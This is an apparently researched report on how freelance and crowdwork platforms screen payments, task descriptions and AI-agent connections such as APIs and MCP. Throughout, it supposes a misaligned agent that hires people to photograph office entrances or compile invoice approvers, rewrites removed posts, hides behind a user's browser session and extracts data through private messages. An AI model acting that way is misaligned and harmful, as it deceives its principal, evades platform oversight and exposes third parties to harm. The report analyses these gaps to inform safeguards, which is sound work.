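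Payment in stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep the value of an ordinary currency, usually the dollar, removes several of the steps described above. The payer keeps them in a wallet controlled by a secret key, and software can create a wallet without a bank. There is no card issuer to authorise the payment, no billing address to match and no chargeback. A platform that accepts stablecoins directly learns that the wallet held enough money and that someone or something with the key sent the payment.

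Most stablecoin payments leave a permanent record on a public ledger, which investigators may be able to access more easily than a bank's files. The ledger shows wallet addresses but not names. Names usually come from an exchange where someone bought tokens with ordinary money, since exchanges in the United States and the EU must identify their customers. If the principal bought the tokens on such an exchange, investigators may be able to trace them back to her. If the agent received them as payment from another wallet, there could be many transfers between the agent and the nearest identified person.

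### Whom the money-laundering rules treat as the customer

If a requester pays by card, her bank has usually checked her identity. A US bank must obtain a customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number before it opens an account. But the bank ordinarily sees only that she spent $25 on a hiring platform, and the platform, which can see what she asked for, doesn't receive the bank's identity records.

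Gig platforms may have duties of their own, depending on how they handle money. According to FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that administers the US Bank Secrecy Act, the act covers "money services businesses", which include companies that transmit money for others. These businesses must have a written programme against money laundering, keep certain records, and report large cash transactions and suspicious activity.

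Holding money in escrow doesn't necessarily make a company a money transmitter. FinCEN's *Application of Money Services Business Regulations to a Company* (2014) concerned a firm that held a buyer's payment for an online purchase until the buyer accepted the goods. FinCEN decided that the firm wasn't a money transmitter, because taking and releasing the money was an integral part of its escrow service. In 2008, it had decided that a firm was a money transmitter because it passed payments confidentially between any consumer and any merchant and took no part in arranging or checking the deals. It reached the same conclusion about a company that stored customers' money and sent it to merchants on the customers' instructions. The escrow ruling is based on one firm's facts and doesn't settle whether any gig platform is a money transmitter, but Payment Escrow Inc. does something very similar.

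Other exemptions depend on the company's relationship with the person who gets paid. One of FinCEN's four conditions for exempting a payment processor is that it has an agreement with at least the seller or creditor who receives the money. The processor doesn't need one with the buyer. California exempts a company that collects money as the payee's agent, but the payee must have appointed it in a written contract, and paying the company must settle the payer's debt.

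In *Agent of Payee exemption for Online Travel Marketplace, Payroll Processing exemption* (2021), California's financial regulator, the DFPI, found that an unnamed marketplace for independent contractors didn't qualify for the agent-of-payee exemption. Its terms of use didn't say that contractors appointed it as their agent, or that paying it settled the client's debt. Amazon's agreement for Mechanical Turk included both terms for prepaid tasks. Workers appointed Amazon Payments, Inc. as their agent, and a requester's debt for approved work ended when that company received the money, even if it then failed to pay the worker. Neither of California's conditions requires the company to find out who the payer is.

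EU rules produce a similar result. Banks and payment institutions must identify a customer when they begin a business relationship. For one-off transactions, they generally must do so only at €15,000 or more, or above €1,000 for a transfer of funds, but they must do so at any amount if they have a suspicion. A company that handles payments between other people usually needs a licence, unless it acts as a commercial agent for only the payer or only the payee. A platform that serves both sides will therefore often leave the money to a licensed payment company. That company opens an account for the worker, who becomes its customer, while the requester may be a customer only of the bank that issued the card. Upwork said in its annual report for 2025 that it may have to become a licensed payment institution in Europe, or may choose to.

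The arrangement changes when the requester is the payment company's own customer, as she is when she pays from a PayPal balance. PayPal (2009) says it screens customers against government watch lists and may ask for identity documents when they open an account or in a later review. These checks would cover the account holder, not the task.

Upwork gives two accounts of why it does KYC. Upwork's *Know Your Customer (KYC) identity information* describes it as a US Treasury requirement under the Patriot Act. In its annual report, Upwork says it has "voluntarily implemented" its anti-money-laundering programme. The annual report is probably the better guide to how the company sees its legal position, since investors can sue over what it contains and it is consistent with FinCEN's escrow ruling. But Upwork may have little choice about running the programme, because it relies on banks and payment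 partners. It warns investors that these partners could raise their rates or withdraw if it fell short of their compliance standards.

Upwork may also have a company with stricter duties. *Upwork Payments Inc*, an entry in the Indiana Department of Financial Institutions' register, shows that a company of that name has held a money transmitter licence since March 2024. The entry doesn't show whether payments between clients and freelancers go through that company.

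The KYC checks apply to clients as well as freelancers. Upwork tags its KYC help page for clients, freelancers and agencies, and on another page tells Enterprise clients that the KYC programme is one reason it might ask them to verify their identity. Neither page commits Upwork to checking every client. Upwork says it does regular checks, sometimes without asking the user for anything and sometimes by asking them to confirm their legal name, birthday, address, and Social Security or tax number.

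Upwork's description of KYC comes closer to covering the purpose of a task than anything else in its payment rules. Upwork defines KYC as including checks that a person "does what they say they are doing", and says it may contact users to verify that they are using the site as intended. Banks use this kind of check to learn what an account is for. For example, they might check whether a customer who claims to run a bakery has a bakery's income. Upwork doesn't explain how it applies the idea. If its checks work like a bank's, they could expose a fake marketing agency that moves $80,000 a month to one freelancer, but they would be much less likely to reveal why a real marketing agency wanted a list of names.

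Platforms can reasonably examine the payee more closely than the payer. The payer's bank has already identified her, so a second check would mostly repeat the first, and a launderer gets what he wanted when the payee takes the money out. But the client can also be the source of dirty money, because two accomplices can pose as client and freelancer to move the proceeds of a crime. Stolen cards also enter on the client's side. Upwork acknowledges in the annual report that it has been held liable for unauthorised card use, and that card networks can fine a company with too many chargebacks or bar it from doing business with them. Upwork therefore has a strong reason to look for stolen cards, but it faces no comparable loss when a client pays for a harmful task with her own card.

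### Ten errands at $25

Ten errands at $25 each, charged to one valid card, come to $250 before fees. Each errand costs a quarter of what the early RentAHuman listing offered someone for holding a sign. Suppose two requesters each order ten errands using a card with a good history. One is a caterer who wants photographs of the lunch menus at ten cafés. The other is an agent that has decided, for its own reasons, to have ten people photograph ten office entrances.

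The issuer sees charges from the same merchant for the same amounts. The table lists some patterns that might seem to reveal the agent, with ordinary explanations for them.

| Pattern in the payment data | How the caterer might produce it | How the agent might produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal amounts | She pays a flat rate for each café | It sets one price and uses it ten times |
| Ten payments within a minute | She saves them up and pays in one session | It places the orders one after another |
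| Payment at three in the morning | She does her accounts after a late event | It runs at all hours |
| A new virtual card with a $250 limit | Her bookkeeper wants to control spending | Its principal wants to control spending |
| No dispute afterwards | She got her photographs | Its principal hasn't looked at the statement |

Speed may be the best clue of these, but it would produce many false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that a platform has 100,000 requesters, of which 100 are agents, and that every agent pays in rapid bursts while only 1 percent of the others do. A rule that flagged rapid bursts would catch all 100 agents and 999 people. Agents would make up a larger share of those flagged as they became more common. Even then, the flag would show only that software was probably paying, and wouldn't distinguish an agent paying for photos of menus from one paying for photos of entrances.

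The burst is weaker evidence because Upwork lets a client fund several milestones in one session. According to ConductAtlas, each payment counts as a separate authorisation with its own transaction identifier under terms updated in July 2026, and the client has to review and confirm the individual payments before submitting the batch. Ten nearly simultaneous payments could therefore come from a person who had reviewed each one.

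ConductAtlas reports that Upwork also leaves payment to the user when she connects an AI agent, and that its test terms bar the agent from moving money by itself. This is a stronger safeguard against a misaligned agent than anything in the card system, because the shop owner could see an errand she hadn't asked for. It works only if she reads what she confirms and the agent can't use her login. Signed payment mandates are meant to attach similar evidence to the payment itself by recording what a principal has allowed an agent to buy.

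The reporting rules are unlikely to help at this scale. US money services businesses have long had to report suspicious activity of $2,000 or more, and may report smaller amounts. It would take 80 errands at $25 each to reach $2,000, and someone would still have to find them suspicious. In the EU, ten separate $25 charges could exceed the limits for small payments, causing the bank to ask the cardholder for approval partway through. A single $250 charge might prompt one request, or none if the payment firm judged it low-risk.

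A spending limit is more dependable. If ten errands use up a card's $250 limit, the agent can't buy an eleventh with it, whatever its aim and however well it writes. The limit caps the principal's loss, but the harm from an errand has little to do with its price, and the agent may have needed only the ten photographs of entrances it already bought.

Payment records become more useful if somebody later complains. The platform can connect each photograph to a worker, a task and a transaction, and investigators with legal authority can ask the card issuer for the cardholder's name. This may lead them to a dishonest person who used his own card, but if he used a stolen one, it leads them to the victim of the theft. In the misaligned agent's case, they would reach an honest shop owner, who might not have known about the ten errands until they contacted him.

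## Rules and screening applied to the text of a task

A card issuer can't tell a caterer who wants photographs of menus from an agent that wants photographs of office entrances, but the platform can read their task descriptions, which have to differ. How much that helps depends on the platform's rules and on who or what checks the descriptions against them.

### What requesters may not ask for

Amazon wrote its rules for Mechanical Turk with small online tasks in mind. The *Acceptable Use Policy* barred requesters from asking workers for an email address or phone number, making them register at another website, or paying them to write fake reviews. Tasks could not require workers to download spyware or break another site's terms. Amazon allowed legal adult content if the task's title carried a warning and the workers had agreed in advance to see it.

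Upwork accepts professional work that people can do remotely, so a client may hire someone to build an app but not a fence. It bans hacking, phishing tools, fake reviews, academic cheating and any job that could harm the worker or anyone else. It also refuses some jobs that are usually lawful, such as money transfers, currency exchange and jobs that mostly consist of buying things for the client, presumably because thieves and money launderers need people to do them.

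Fiverr bans users from requesting forbidden services as well as offering them, and it may act against users who disguise such a service under a misleading title or category. The many forbidden services include forged documents, unauthorised access to accounts, and deepfakes intended to deceive. Under its *Community Standards*, Fiverr may permanently suspend users for fake reviews.

Taskrabbit's rules are much shorter. Its *Community Standards Policy* prohibits clients from requesting tasks that violate Taskrabbit's policies or the law, or that create an unreasonable risk to others. Taskrabbit's *What is a Prohibited Task, and why is it important?* sets more specific rules for its separate delivery service, excluding loads such as weapons, drugs, alcohol, flammable liquids and live animals.

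Prolific bars researchers from collecting names, phone numbers or home addresses, and from recruiting anyone under 18. It also bans in-person activities, including asking participants to visit a particular place or sending them items to use.

The table groups these rules by what the requester wants. "Not found" means the rules discussed here contain no specific ban, though a general one may still apply.

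| What the requester wants | Mechanical Turk (past rules) | Upwork | Fiverr | Taskrabbit | Prolific |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts or sign-ups on other sites | Banned if the task required registration | No referral sign-ups; nothing that breaks another site's terms | No fake followers; nothing that breaks another site's terms | Not found | Not found |
| Personal data | No collecting it from workers; no third parties' data in a task | No investigating individuals; business contact lists allowed | No private contact details or scraping of social media; some business data allowed | Not found | No directly identifying data about participants |
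| Fake reviews | Banned | Banned | Banned | Not found | Not found |
| Illegal acts | Banned, with phishing and malware as examples | Banned, with hacking and fraud as examples | Banned, with forgery and hacking as examples | Banned in general terms | Participants can report legally problematic studies |
| Dangerous work | "Harmful" activities banned | Banned; most on-site work also excluded | Harmful services and dangerous goods banned | No unreasonable risk; hazardous loads excluded from deliveries | All in-person activities banned |

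Some of these bans depend only on the form of the task. Prolific doesn't let researchers send participants anywhere, so it doesn't need to know why a researcher wants someone to go to the post office. Upwork also excludes most on-site work, with exceptions for its Enterprise customers and for photography and video at events. Such a rule blocks a fraudster who wants a package collected, but it also blocks people who need the same errand done because they work during post office hours. Taskrabbit couldn't adopt it because its business depends on in-person tasks.

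Other bans depend on a task's purpose, and the rules often forbid one job while allowing another that looks almost the same. Upwork lets clients hire people to test a computer system for security weaknesses but not to hack one. The technical work may be identical, and the difference is whether the system's owner agreed to it. Upwork's published job rules don't require the client to attach the owner's consent.

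Permitted and prohibited jobs are even harder to tell apart when they involve personal data. A client can't use Upwork to investigate an individual, but Upwork expressly allows jobs that gather names, emails and phone numbers for marketing or lead generation (finding possible customers). The woman who wanted to know who approves invoices at 40 local firms could describe her job as lead generation and stay within the wording of the rule. Fiverr permits business-related data if the freelancer compiles it afresh for each order, but forbids using personal data for phishing or scams. Both companies prohibit her planned use of the list, but her request looks like one they allow.

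### Who has to explain the purpose

Platforms could more easily enforce bans on certain purposes if requesters had to state their purpose. Prolific asks new researchers with personal email addresses for the aim of their research. The job rules of Upwork, Fiverr and Taskrabbit don't require a separate statement of purpose. Clients often explain what the work is for to get a better result, but they can leave it out.

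Requesters on Mechanical Turk agreed to describe their tasks accurately, but they didn't have to explain why they wanted the work done. Amazon also banned them from posting tasks for third parties without its written consent. This gave Amazon a way to ask who a task was for, but only if somebody told it that a third party was involved.

At universities, an ethics committee, called an institutional review board or IRB in the United States, reads a research plan, examines its purpose and decides whether the work may begin. Prolific helps researchers prepare their applications but leaves each institution to decide whether a study meets its requirements. Its guide doesn't mention Prolific checking that a study has been approved. Prolific's *Publishing your study* says that before publishing, the researcher reads a list of "final checks" and ticks a box to confirm that her study meets them.

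Requiring ethics approval from everyone wouldn't work on Prolific as it now operates, because it is also open to companies, AI developers, pollsters and independent consultants, many of whom will have no ethics committee to ask. Even at a university, the committee approves a plan and may never see the study that the researcher publishes. *Guidelines for Academic Requesters*, a 2014 code for researchers using Mechanical Turk, tried to bring the plan and the study closer by telling researchers to include the site's terms of service in their ethics application.

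### What happens to a post on Upwork

Upwork publishes the most about how it screens requests. According to Upwork, language models trained using its policies evaluate every new job post. The company generally automates decisions when the model is confident and a mistake would do little damage, and sends the rest to staff. In 2025, software alone enforced 37.2 percent of the job-post takedowns that Upwork's automated models suggested, and a person reviewed the rest.

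Freelancers on Upwork can flag a job post for reasons that include payment outside the platform, a client misrepresenting their identity, and a job that is "illegal or unethical". If staff find a violation, they may warn the client, restrict the client's account until they fix the problem, or block them permanently. A restricted client can't post new jobs but can still manage and complete current work. This is fair to a freelancer halfway through a project, but it could also allow a harmful job to be completed.

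The company's two annual reports give these figures.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| User reports received | 501,480 | 240,800 |
| Reports that led to action | 199,019 | 79,976 |
| Median time to review a report | 48 minutes | 22 minutes |
| Appeals against moderation suspensions | 22,528 | 110,487 |
| Appeals approved | 14,844 | 32,980 |

User reports halved, which fits Upwork's statement that its filters now stop more bad posts before anyone sees them. The drop could also mean that fewer people report them, and the totals include reports about freelancers as well as clients. Appeals rose, but this is also hard to interpret because Upwork introduced a simpler way to appeal from inside the account in 2025.

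Upwork removed 827,265 job posts in 2024, but many of the common reasons for removal are more mundane than an attempt to hire someone for something bad. Upwork's *Why was my job post removed?* mentions reposting a job that is still open, using the same title twice, naming the company, and suggesting a chat on WhatsApp. Some of these rules protect freelancers from scams. They also protect Upwork's fees, since a client and freelancer who can find each other elsewhere may stop paying them.

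The filters miss some posts. Of the user-flagged job posts that Upwork acted on in 2024, its automated systems had already detected 87 percent, so users found the other 13 percent first. Even the 87 percent had been visible long enough for somebody to flag them. If a job takes an hour, stopping the post in time matters more than detecting it.

The filters also make mistakes in the other direction. In 2024, users appealed against 9,894 permanent suspensions and Upwork reversed 4,054 of them, about 41 percent. People with a good case are more likely to appeal, so this isn't the error rate for all suspensions. It does suggest that a substantial number of innocent users lost their accounts for a while. (Most of the other approved appeals that year concerned temporary suspensions that ended because the user had done what Upwork asked.)

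Upwork requires its automated models to reach a sustained accuracy of at least 90 percent for minor penalties on job posts and 95 percent for permanent blocks, but it doesn't define accuracy. It could mean the share of penalties that were correct, in which case up to one minor penalty in ten could be wrong. It could also mean the share of all posts classified correctly. That would be a weak standard, because if 2 percent of posts broke the rules, a filter that approved everything would be 98 percent accurate. Under either definition, an outsider couldn't tell from the accuracy figure how many harmful posts got through.

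In 2025, Upwork introduced improved language models for screening job posts, which caught nearly 40,000 violating jobs that neither its other models nor users' reports had detected. That is close to 2 percent of the just over two million jobs posted that year. This is decent evidence that software that can interpret the meaning of a post finds violations that older methods miss. But Upwork doesn't break the 40,000 down by rule, so they could be mostly fake reviews and phishing tools or mostly unpaid trial work.

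Upwork also began to look for "ghost jobs", which clients post without intending to hire anyone. Its system identifies clients who repeatedly close jobs without hiring, and Upwork warns them before blocking them. Upwork can't identify these clients from a single post, because it has to compare what they write with what they do afterwards. A platform could look for other false descriptions the same way, but it would need something to compare the text with, and a client who uses a photograph to plan a burglary, for example, does so off the platform.

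### Fewer figures elsewhere

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to publish moderation data at least once a year (European Commission, *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity*, 2026). Fiverr's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report 2024* covers the EU from 17 February to 31 December 2024. Fiverr checks for suspicious keywords, applies fixed rules, uses models trained on moderators' past decisions, and sends uncertain cases to staff. It rejected 44,086 Gigs as prohibited services and blocked 7,918 users for the same reason.

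Fiverr received 78,376 notices about inappropriate Gigs, which freelancers post, but gives no separate count of improper requests from clients. Its numbers therefore mostly describe the screening of workers. Clients often send requests in private messages, so the freelancer may be the first person able to object. Fiverr tells freelancers to contact customer support about requests that worry them.

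The policy pages of Taskrabbit and Prolific give no figures for rejected tasks or studies. Amazon's policy pages for Mechanical Turk gave none either, and its 2020 account of marketplace integrity described the speed of its investigations but gave no count of removed tasks. An outsider can't tell from these documents whether the platforms stop many harmful requests, stop few, or rarely receive any.

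Screening is harder when the task is hosted on another site. Prolific can see a study's name, description, participant filters and link, but not the answers participants submit through an outside survey tool. Staff could open the link and read the questions, but the researcher can often edit the survey afterward. Prolific locks most details of a study once it is published, but this doesn't lock the outside survey.

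Amazon Mechanical Turk had the same problem with tasks that requesters hosted on their own servers. It warned workers to protect themselves against scams and phishing because it wasn't directly involved in creating the tasks. Workers who saw something suspicious could click "Report this HIT" and choose "Policy Violation".

### Turkopticon and the workers' own check

Workers on Mechanical Turk also protected themselves by reviewing requesters on Turkopticon, an independent site. A browser add-on displayed the ratings as workers looked through tasks on Amazon's site. According to Turkopticon (2014), workers could score a requester in four categories: "comm" for how well the requester communicated, "pay" for how much the tasks paid, and "fair" and "fast" for how fairly and promptly the requester approved the work.

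A reviewer could also report that a requester had broken Amazon's terms. Turkopticon counted those reports separately from the four scores and made the count available to other software. For example, a requester who paid generously for a survey but broke the terms by demanding a phone number might score well on pay and speed, but other workers could still see from the count that she had been reported. According to the guidelines for academics, some workers would respond to a breach by flagging it in a review and reporting it to Amazon.

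Turkopticon tried to keep requesters from erasing criticism. It didn't delete reviews when a requester asked, or even when the reviewer did, except for accidental duplicates. Moderators could hide a review that was abusive or looked like a requester praising herself, but only if it had at least two flags, one of them from a moderator. The site didn't promise that accusations were correct, and a moderator might leave up a review that wrongly accused a requester of violating Amazon's terms.

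The ratings applied to requesters, not individual tasks, though reviews of single tasks were under consideration. Rating requesters suited the problems workers complained about most, since a requester who rejects good work will probably do it again. It was less suited to a requester who posted one harmful task among many harmless ones, and it gave no protection against new requesters. A requester who paid well, answered questions politely and approved all work within an hour would also get excellent scores regardless of how she used the results.

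Workers sometimes uncovered a hidden purpose. Turkopticon recounts that workers discovered a secret field experiment that researchers were running on the site, and sent formal complaints to the ethics board at the researchers' institution. Workers who compare notes can notice a pattern that none of them would see alone. In this case, the experiment was also on their own community's site, which they knew well, and they had a board to complain to.

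A worker also has an advantage over a filter because she does the task. A worker sent to photograph an office entrance may notice that the instructions are oddly specific about the alarm panel. But she has already made the trip for $25, which she may lose if she leaves, and the most likely explanation is still innocent. Prolific asks participants who are worried about a study to send its name, the researcher's name and as much detail as they can (*Sensitive or disturbing study content*). Such reporting works best when the worker sees something wrong in the study itself.

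### How much open abuse there used to be

In *Dirty Jobs*, Motoyama, McCoy, Levchenko and colleagues (2011) studied what requesters asked for when platforms screened less. They collected over 800,000 job posts, spanning more than seven years, from Freelancer.com, a large freelance marketplace. They read and categorised a sample, then trained software to recognise the categories. Roughly 30 percent of the sample was work that served to abuse other websites, mainly by creating accounts in bulk, producing links and friends on social networks, and helping sites cheat their way up search rankings.

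The researchers also posted jobs of their own and bought the results, which confirmed that workers did deliver such things. They could classify the jobs from the text because clients openly described what they wanted. A client ordering a thousand email accounts had little reason to hide it if nobody removed the post, and the workers needed to know what to make.

In *Serf and Turf*, Wang, Wilson, Zhao and colleagues (2012) studied "crowdturfing", their word for paying crowds to fake public enthusiasm or spread spam. They gathered the records of two Chinese sites that specialised in it, and counted about 76,000 campaigns and 169,000 workers on the larger one, Zhubajie. They also ran harmless advertising campaigns through such sites and found that the workers could reach real users.

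In their comparison with American sites, about 12 percent of the campaigns they examined on Mechanical Turk were crowdturfing, against 70 to 95 percent on four smaller sites. Amazon's ban may account for part of that gap, but the sites also attracted different customers, and a requester whom Amazon turned away could have gone to one of the other four. A platform's rules can therefore reduce abuse on that platform much more than they reduce the total amount of abuse.

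Both studies are too old for their percentages to describe any platform in 2026. They also include only abuse that the researchers could recognise, so a job from 2010 that asked for an innocent-looking spreadsheet for a bad reason would be counted as legitimate.

### Lawful wording and a harmful reason

Language models have since changed both how platforms screen tasks and how scammers write them. A keyword filter catches "fake review" but misses a request for "twenty happy customers who haven't visited yet". A language model can recognize both, which is probably how Upwork found many of its additional 40,000 violations. But Upwork also warns freelancers that scammers now use language models to write longer and more detailed job posts. It still advises them that a detailed, well-written description is a sign of a trustworthy client. That sign becomes less reliable every year, and an AI agent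 with ordinary writing ability will write such a description whatever its aim.

Researchers have also begun to study how to screen tasks that agents post. Mehta and Deshkumar tested seven screening rules on listings from RentAHuman. Better screening should catch more requesters who state what they want, even indirectly. The text of a task provides much less evidence to screen when the requester asks for something lawful.

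A client might ask a freelancer for twenty short reviews of an imaginary café to fill space in a website design. This is a normal job, because designers need sample text. But the client could then put a real café's name on the reviews and publish them, and the freelancer would have written fake reviews without either of them mentioning any. Even a perfect reading of the post would miss this, because the text doesn't show what the client intends. If a requester divides a larger plan among several workers, each post may reveal even less.

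Platforms also help requesters learn what wording to avoid. Upwork usually tells a client why it removed her post and often lets her correct it. This is good practice because most violations are honest mistakes, such as forgetting the WhatsApp rule. But a client with something to hide gets the same explanation, as does an agent, which can rewrite the post in seconds and isn't deterred by embarrassment. Upwork can block a client who keeps breaking its rules, which limits how often she can try on one account. However, a careful requester can use the published lists of banned jobs to do most of the rewriting before the first attempt.

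More detailed rules would help with some tasks. A platform could require human approval for any request to photograph a building's locks, cameras or alarm panel, since few honest clients want such photographs and those who do can explain why. Rules would work less well for photographs of the entrance alone, because a rule strict enough to stop the agent with ten entrances on its list would also stop estate agents, couriers and people checking wheelchair access.

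## Posting tasks through APIs and AI connectors

A client can submit the same post to Upwork from the same account in four ways. Suppose the job is to telephone 40 local firms and find out who approves their invoices. The client can type the post into the website herself, or an AI agent can operate the website for her. A program can send the post with an API key, a secret code that Upwork issues to software it has approved. An AI application can also send it over MCP, once the client has given the application permission to use her account.

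| Channel | What Upwork receives | Earlier check it relies on | Can it tell that software wrote the post? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person in a browser | The text, from a logged-in browser | A phone number or billing method; an ID only if Upwork has asked for one | No |
| An agent operating a browser | The same, perhaps at an unusual pace | The same | Only by guessing from behaviour |
| Software with an API key | The text as structured data, with a credential for an approved use | A verified ID and payment method, a $25,000 history and a stated use | It knows that software sent the post, but not who wrote it |
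| An agent connected by MCP | The text as structured data, with a token for the client's account | Whatever checks the account has passed | It knows that an AI application sent the post, so a model probably wrote it |

Upwork is unlikely to be able to tell whether a person or an AI wrote a post submitted through its website. Its own AI agent, Uma, helps clients write job descriptions (Edgecliffe-Johnson, *Upwork's CEO on the AI agents that try to hire human workers*, 2026), so posts that read like a language model's work are normal there, even when a person has thought hard about the job.

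An agent operating a browser reads the page, decides where to click and fills in the form. If the client has already logged in on that browser, the agent also has her session cookie, the small file that keeps her logged in from page to page. Upwork can still look for behaviour that doesn't seem human. Upwork's *Use bots and other automation properly* defines a bot as any script, extension or outside service that automatically sends requests to the site, collects data, or acts faster or more often than a person could. Using one without permission can lead to a warning, a temporary restriction or a permanent block.

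The detection is automatic and can flag human users too. Upwork warns that an extension that refreshes a page on a timer or watches for new jobs can get an account flagged, even if the owner didn't think of it as automation. Most of Upwork's examples involve loading many pages, as programs that copy data from websites do. Posting one job takes only a few pages, so an agent that posts the invoice job at an ordinary pace is probably much less noticeable to the system than a freelancer who keeps refreshing a page.

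Upwork has the strictest requirements for requesters who want an API key. They must have completed identity verification, have an active verified payment method, and have spent or earned at least $25,000 on the site. They must also describe how they plan to use the API, and Upwork takes about a week to decide. The description concerns the software rather than the purpose of each task, so "Posting jobs from our internal project system" would be a clear answer for both the invoice job and a logo design.

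After that, her software can create and manage job posts automatically, which Upwork advertises as one of the API's uses. Upwork knows that software sent each post, because only software uses this channel. But an employee may have typed the description into a form on the company's intranet, or a model may have generated it. Upwork's limit of 40,000 requests a day is high enough for either.

With MCP, the client connects an AI application to Upwork and grants it the permissions it requests. The application then fetches a list of tools, the actions Upwork's server offers, with a description of the information each one needs. The model chooses a tool and fills in the job's title, description and budget, and the application sends these to Upwork with the client's token. In June 2026, PromptArmor, which sells risk assessments of such connections, listed three tools for Upwork, which search for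 freelancers, display a profile and prepare a job post.

According to Upwork (2026), every MCP connection runs through an authenticated account and relies on the company's existing identity checks. For a new client, those checks may require only a phone number. The client might need years to qualify for an API key but can have an agent post through MCP on the first day. Upwork has a reasonable case for this difference, since it doesn't let agents connected through MCP handle payments. Even so, its strictest checks on automated requesters apply to the API, which someone with an ordinary AI assistant doesn't need to use.

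### What a key or token proves

According to Indeed's *Frequently asked questions* for companies that connect their software to the job site, a company's app has a client ID and a secret, which serve as its username and password. The app exchanges them for an access token, which it attaches to its requests to prove which app it is and what it may do. To act on behalf of a user and the associated employer account, the app must also obtain a code that gives it permission. Upwork similarly gives approved API users an ID and a shared secret.

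Suppose an honest client shows Upwork her passport in January and gets an API key in March. Her developer saves the key on the company's server, and in June a program on that server posts the invoice job. Upwork can confirm that the key is genuine and belongs to the client. But because the June request contains no new evidence about her, Upwork can't tell whether she or the developer asked for the job, or whether an agent with access to the server found the key and used it.

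Short expiry times provide limited protection. Indeed's access tokens last one hour, so someone who copies only a token can't use it for longer than that. But the app can get a new token by presenting its ID and secret again, without anyone present. A person who connects an agent may not handle the credentials again for the rest of the year.

Upwork's common reasons for flagging accounts that have API keys include using a browser token or cookie in a script and sharing keys between users without authorisation. It can catch some of this by detecting a credential in the wrong kind of software. It would have much more trouble detecting when the expected software, using a valid key, does something the account holder never asked for.

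A platform can at least require agents to identify themselves. Salesforce, which sells business software, requires outside agents that use its APIs to keep "clear and distinct identities". This is only a contractual duty unless the platform also checks something, such as a signed agent identity. But it does distinguish an agent from its user, a difference that a token for the user's account tends to hide. According to Adobe, an agent that a client connects to Workfront, its project-management software, acts with the client's account and permissions, and its actions have the same effect as the client's own.

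### Software as the requester on Mechanical Turk

Software had been posting tasks on Mechanical Turk for years before AI agents could. In its agreement, Amazon expected users to access the site "by automated means" and licensed them to use its APIs and software development kits.

Under their agreement with Amazon Mechanical Turk, workers could not use robots, scripts or other automated methods as a substitute for their own intelligence or judgement. They could run scripts that left the judgement to them, as long as the scripts didn't store data from the site or call it continuously at high frequency. Amazon Mechanical Turk explained in its acceptable use policy that requesters came to the marketplace for human judgement. It also made users responsible for any script they ran.

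This rule made sense when requesters were paying for answers from people. A worker who used a bot to label photographs was cheating the requester, who had paid for a person to look at them. Posting the photographs through a program cheated nobody, provided that the workers got paid. So the agreement protected requesters from automated workers but didn't require a person's judgement on the requester's side. It didn't have to address a program's own purposes for the labels, because a person had decided what to ask and written the code that asked it.

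Amazon barred requesters from letting any other "person or entity" request tasks through their accounts, but it is unclear whether this would have covered an AI agent. A requester who used a script to send out a thousand photographs was plainly requesting the tasks herself, because the script was her tool. An agent that decides which tasks to post looks less like a tool, but it isn't a person, and "entity" in a contract normally means a company or other organisation. The most natural reading is that the clause forbade a requester to lend her account to someone else but allowed her to connect it to an agent. If another company ran the agent and decided what it posted, that company might have counted as the entity.

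### How Upwork opened its site to agents

In March 2026, Upwork's chief executive, Hayden Brown, told Edgecliffe-Johnson that AI agents were visiting the site and trying to create accounts, post jobs and hire people. She said the volume was small and the agents were "not very good at it". She attributed this to their poor grasp of the work they wanted done, and didn't credit Upwork's checks with stopping them. Her explanation suggests the problem could grow as models improve, because a better model would write a better brief and get past the same phone check.

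Upwork responded by opening its platform to AI agents in stages. Its ChatGPT app, launched in April, let users draft a job post in the chat and then sent them to Upwork to scope the project and start the work, according to The AI Economy's *You Can Now Use Upwork in ChatGPT to Find Freelancers* (2026). A similar connector for Claude followed on 17 June, letting users create a post in the conversation and continue to Upwork's site to hire (Upwork, 2026). At the end of June, Upwork began inviting users to test a wider MCP connection. On 10 August, it opened its MCP server to every client and freelancer at no extra cost, through Claude, ChatGPT, the coding tool Cursor or any other product that supports MCP.

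Opening the server was probably better than leaving agents to use the website. Agents were coming anyway, and when one uses the server, Upwork has a record that an AI application was involved and can decide which tools to offer it. But clients don't have to use the server. A client who wants to hide her agent can let it operate her browser, which breaks the rules on bots, and Upwork may not notice if the agent doesn't click too fast.

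Upwork's current help pages describe many more agent actions than the three tools of June allowed. Claude drafts job posts, invitations, messages and milestones, and the client approves each before Claude sends or publishes it. The client can also have Claude decline applicants and pause or end contracts, but must go to upwork.com to fund a milestone, approve a payment or change a contract's weekly limit on hours. In ChatGPT, according to Upwork, a client can prepare an offer in the chat but must finish and send it on the website.

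Upwork's page on Claude contradicts itself about where a job post is published. According to one passage, Claude publishes the approved post directly to the marketplace with no redirect, but according to a later answer, clients still complete and publish it on Upwork. The later answer is probably outdated text from June. According to the ChatGPT page's answer to the same question, clients no longer have to leave the chat.

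For the invoice job, an agent could write and publish the post, invite freelancers, sort their proposals and draft an offer. If the client approved these steps carelessly, she might not look closely at the job until Upwork asked her for money. A check at that point is a good way to stop an agent from overspending, but it protects information less well. An agent could ask each applicant, as a work sample, to name the person who approves invoices at one of the 40 firms, and it might have most of the list before it hired anyone. Upwork should catch this under its rules against unpaid work if the request is in the post, but a less direct request in private messages would be harder to catch.

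### Who asks for the approval

The client's approval of a draft is supposed to keep the AI application in check, so it matters a lot who confirms that the client has approved.

Upwork doesn't let Claude fund a milestone, so Claude gives the client a link to upwork.com instead. If the server has no tool for funding milestones, neither an agent nor an outsider who has hijacked the agent can fund one through the server.

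Most of the evidence suggests that whether a client reviews a draft before it is posted depends on the AI application. An MCP server receives a request to publish a post and a token identifying the client's account, but it has no access to the client's screen. It can send back a preview and wait for a second request, or have the application ask the user a question, but the reply comes through the same application. *Safety and approvals*, a guide to the French AI company Mistral's agent product Work, describes how Work stops and asks the user before it creates, changes, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside system. Another application might ask once and save the answer, and a client who wrote her own could leave the question out.

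Upwork doesn't say in its announcement or help pages whether its server checks that a person approved a draft. A customer quoted in the August announcement praises how every action that changes anything "requires my explicit confirmation", but he was describing his experience with one AI assistant, and Upwork accepts any compatible product.

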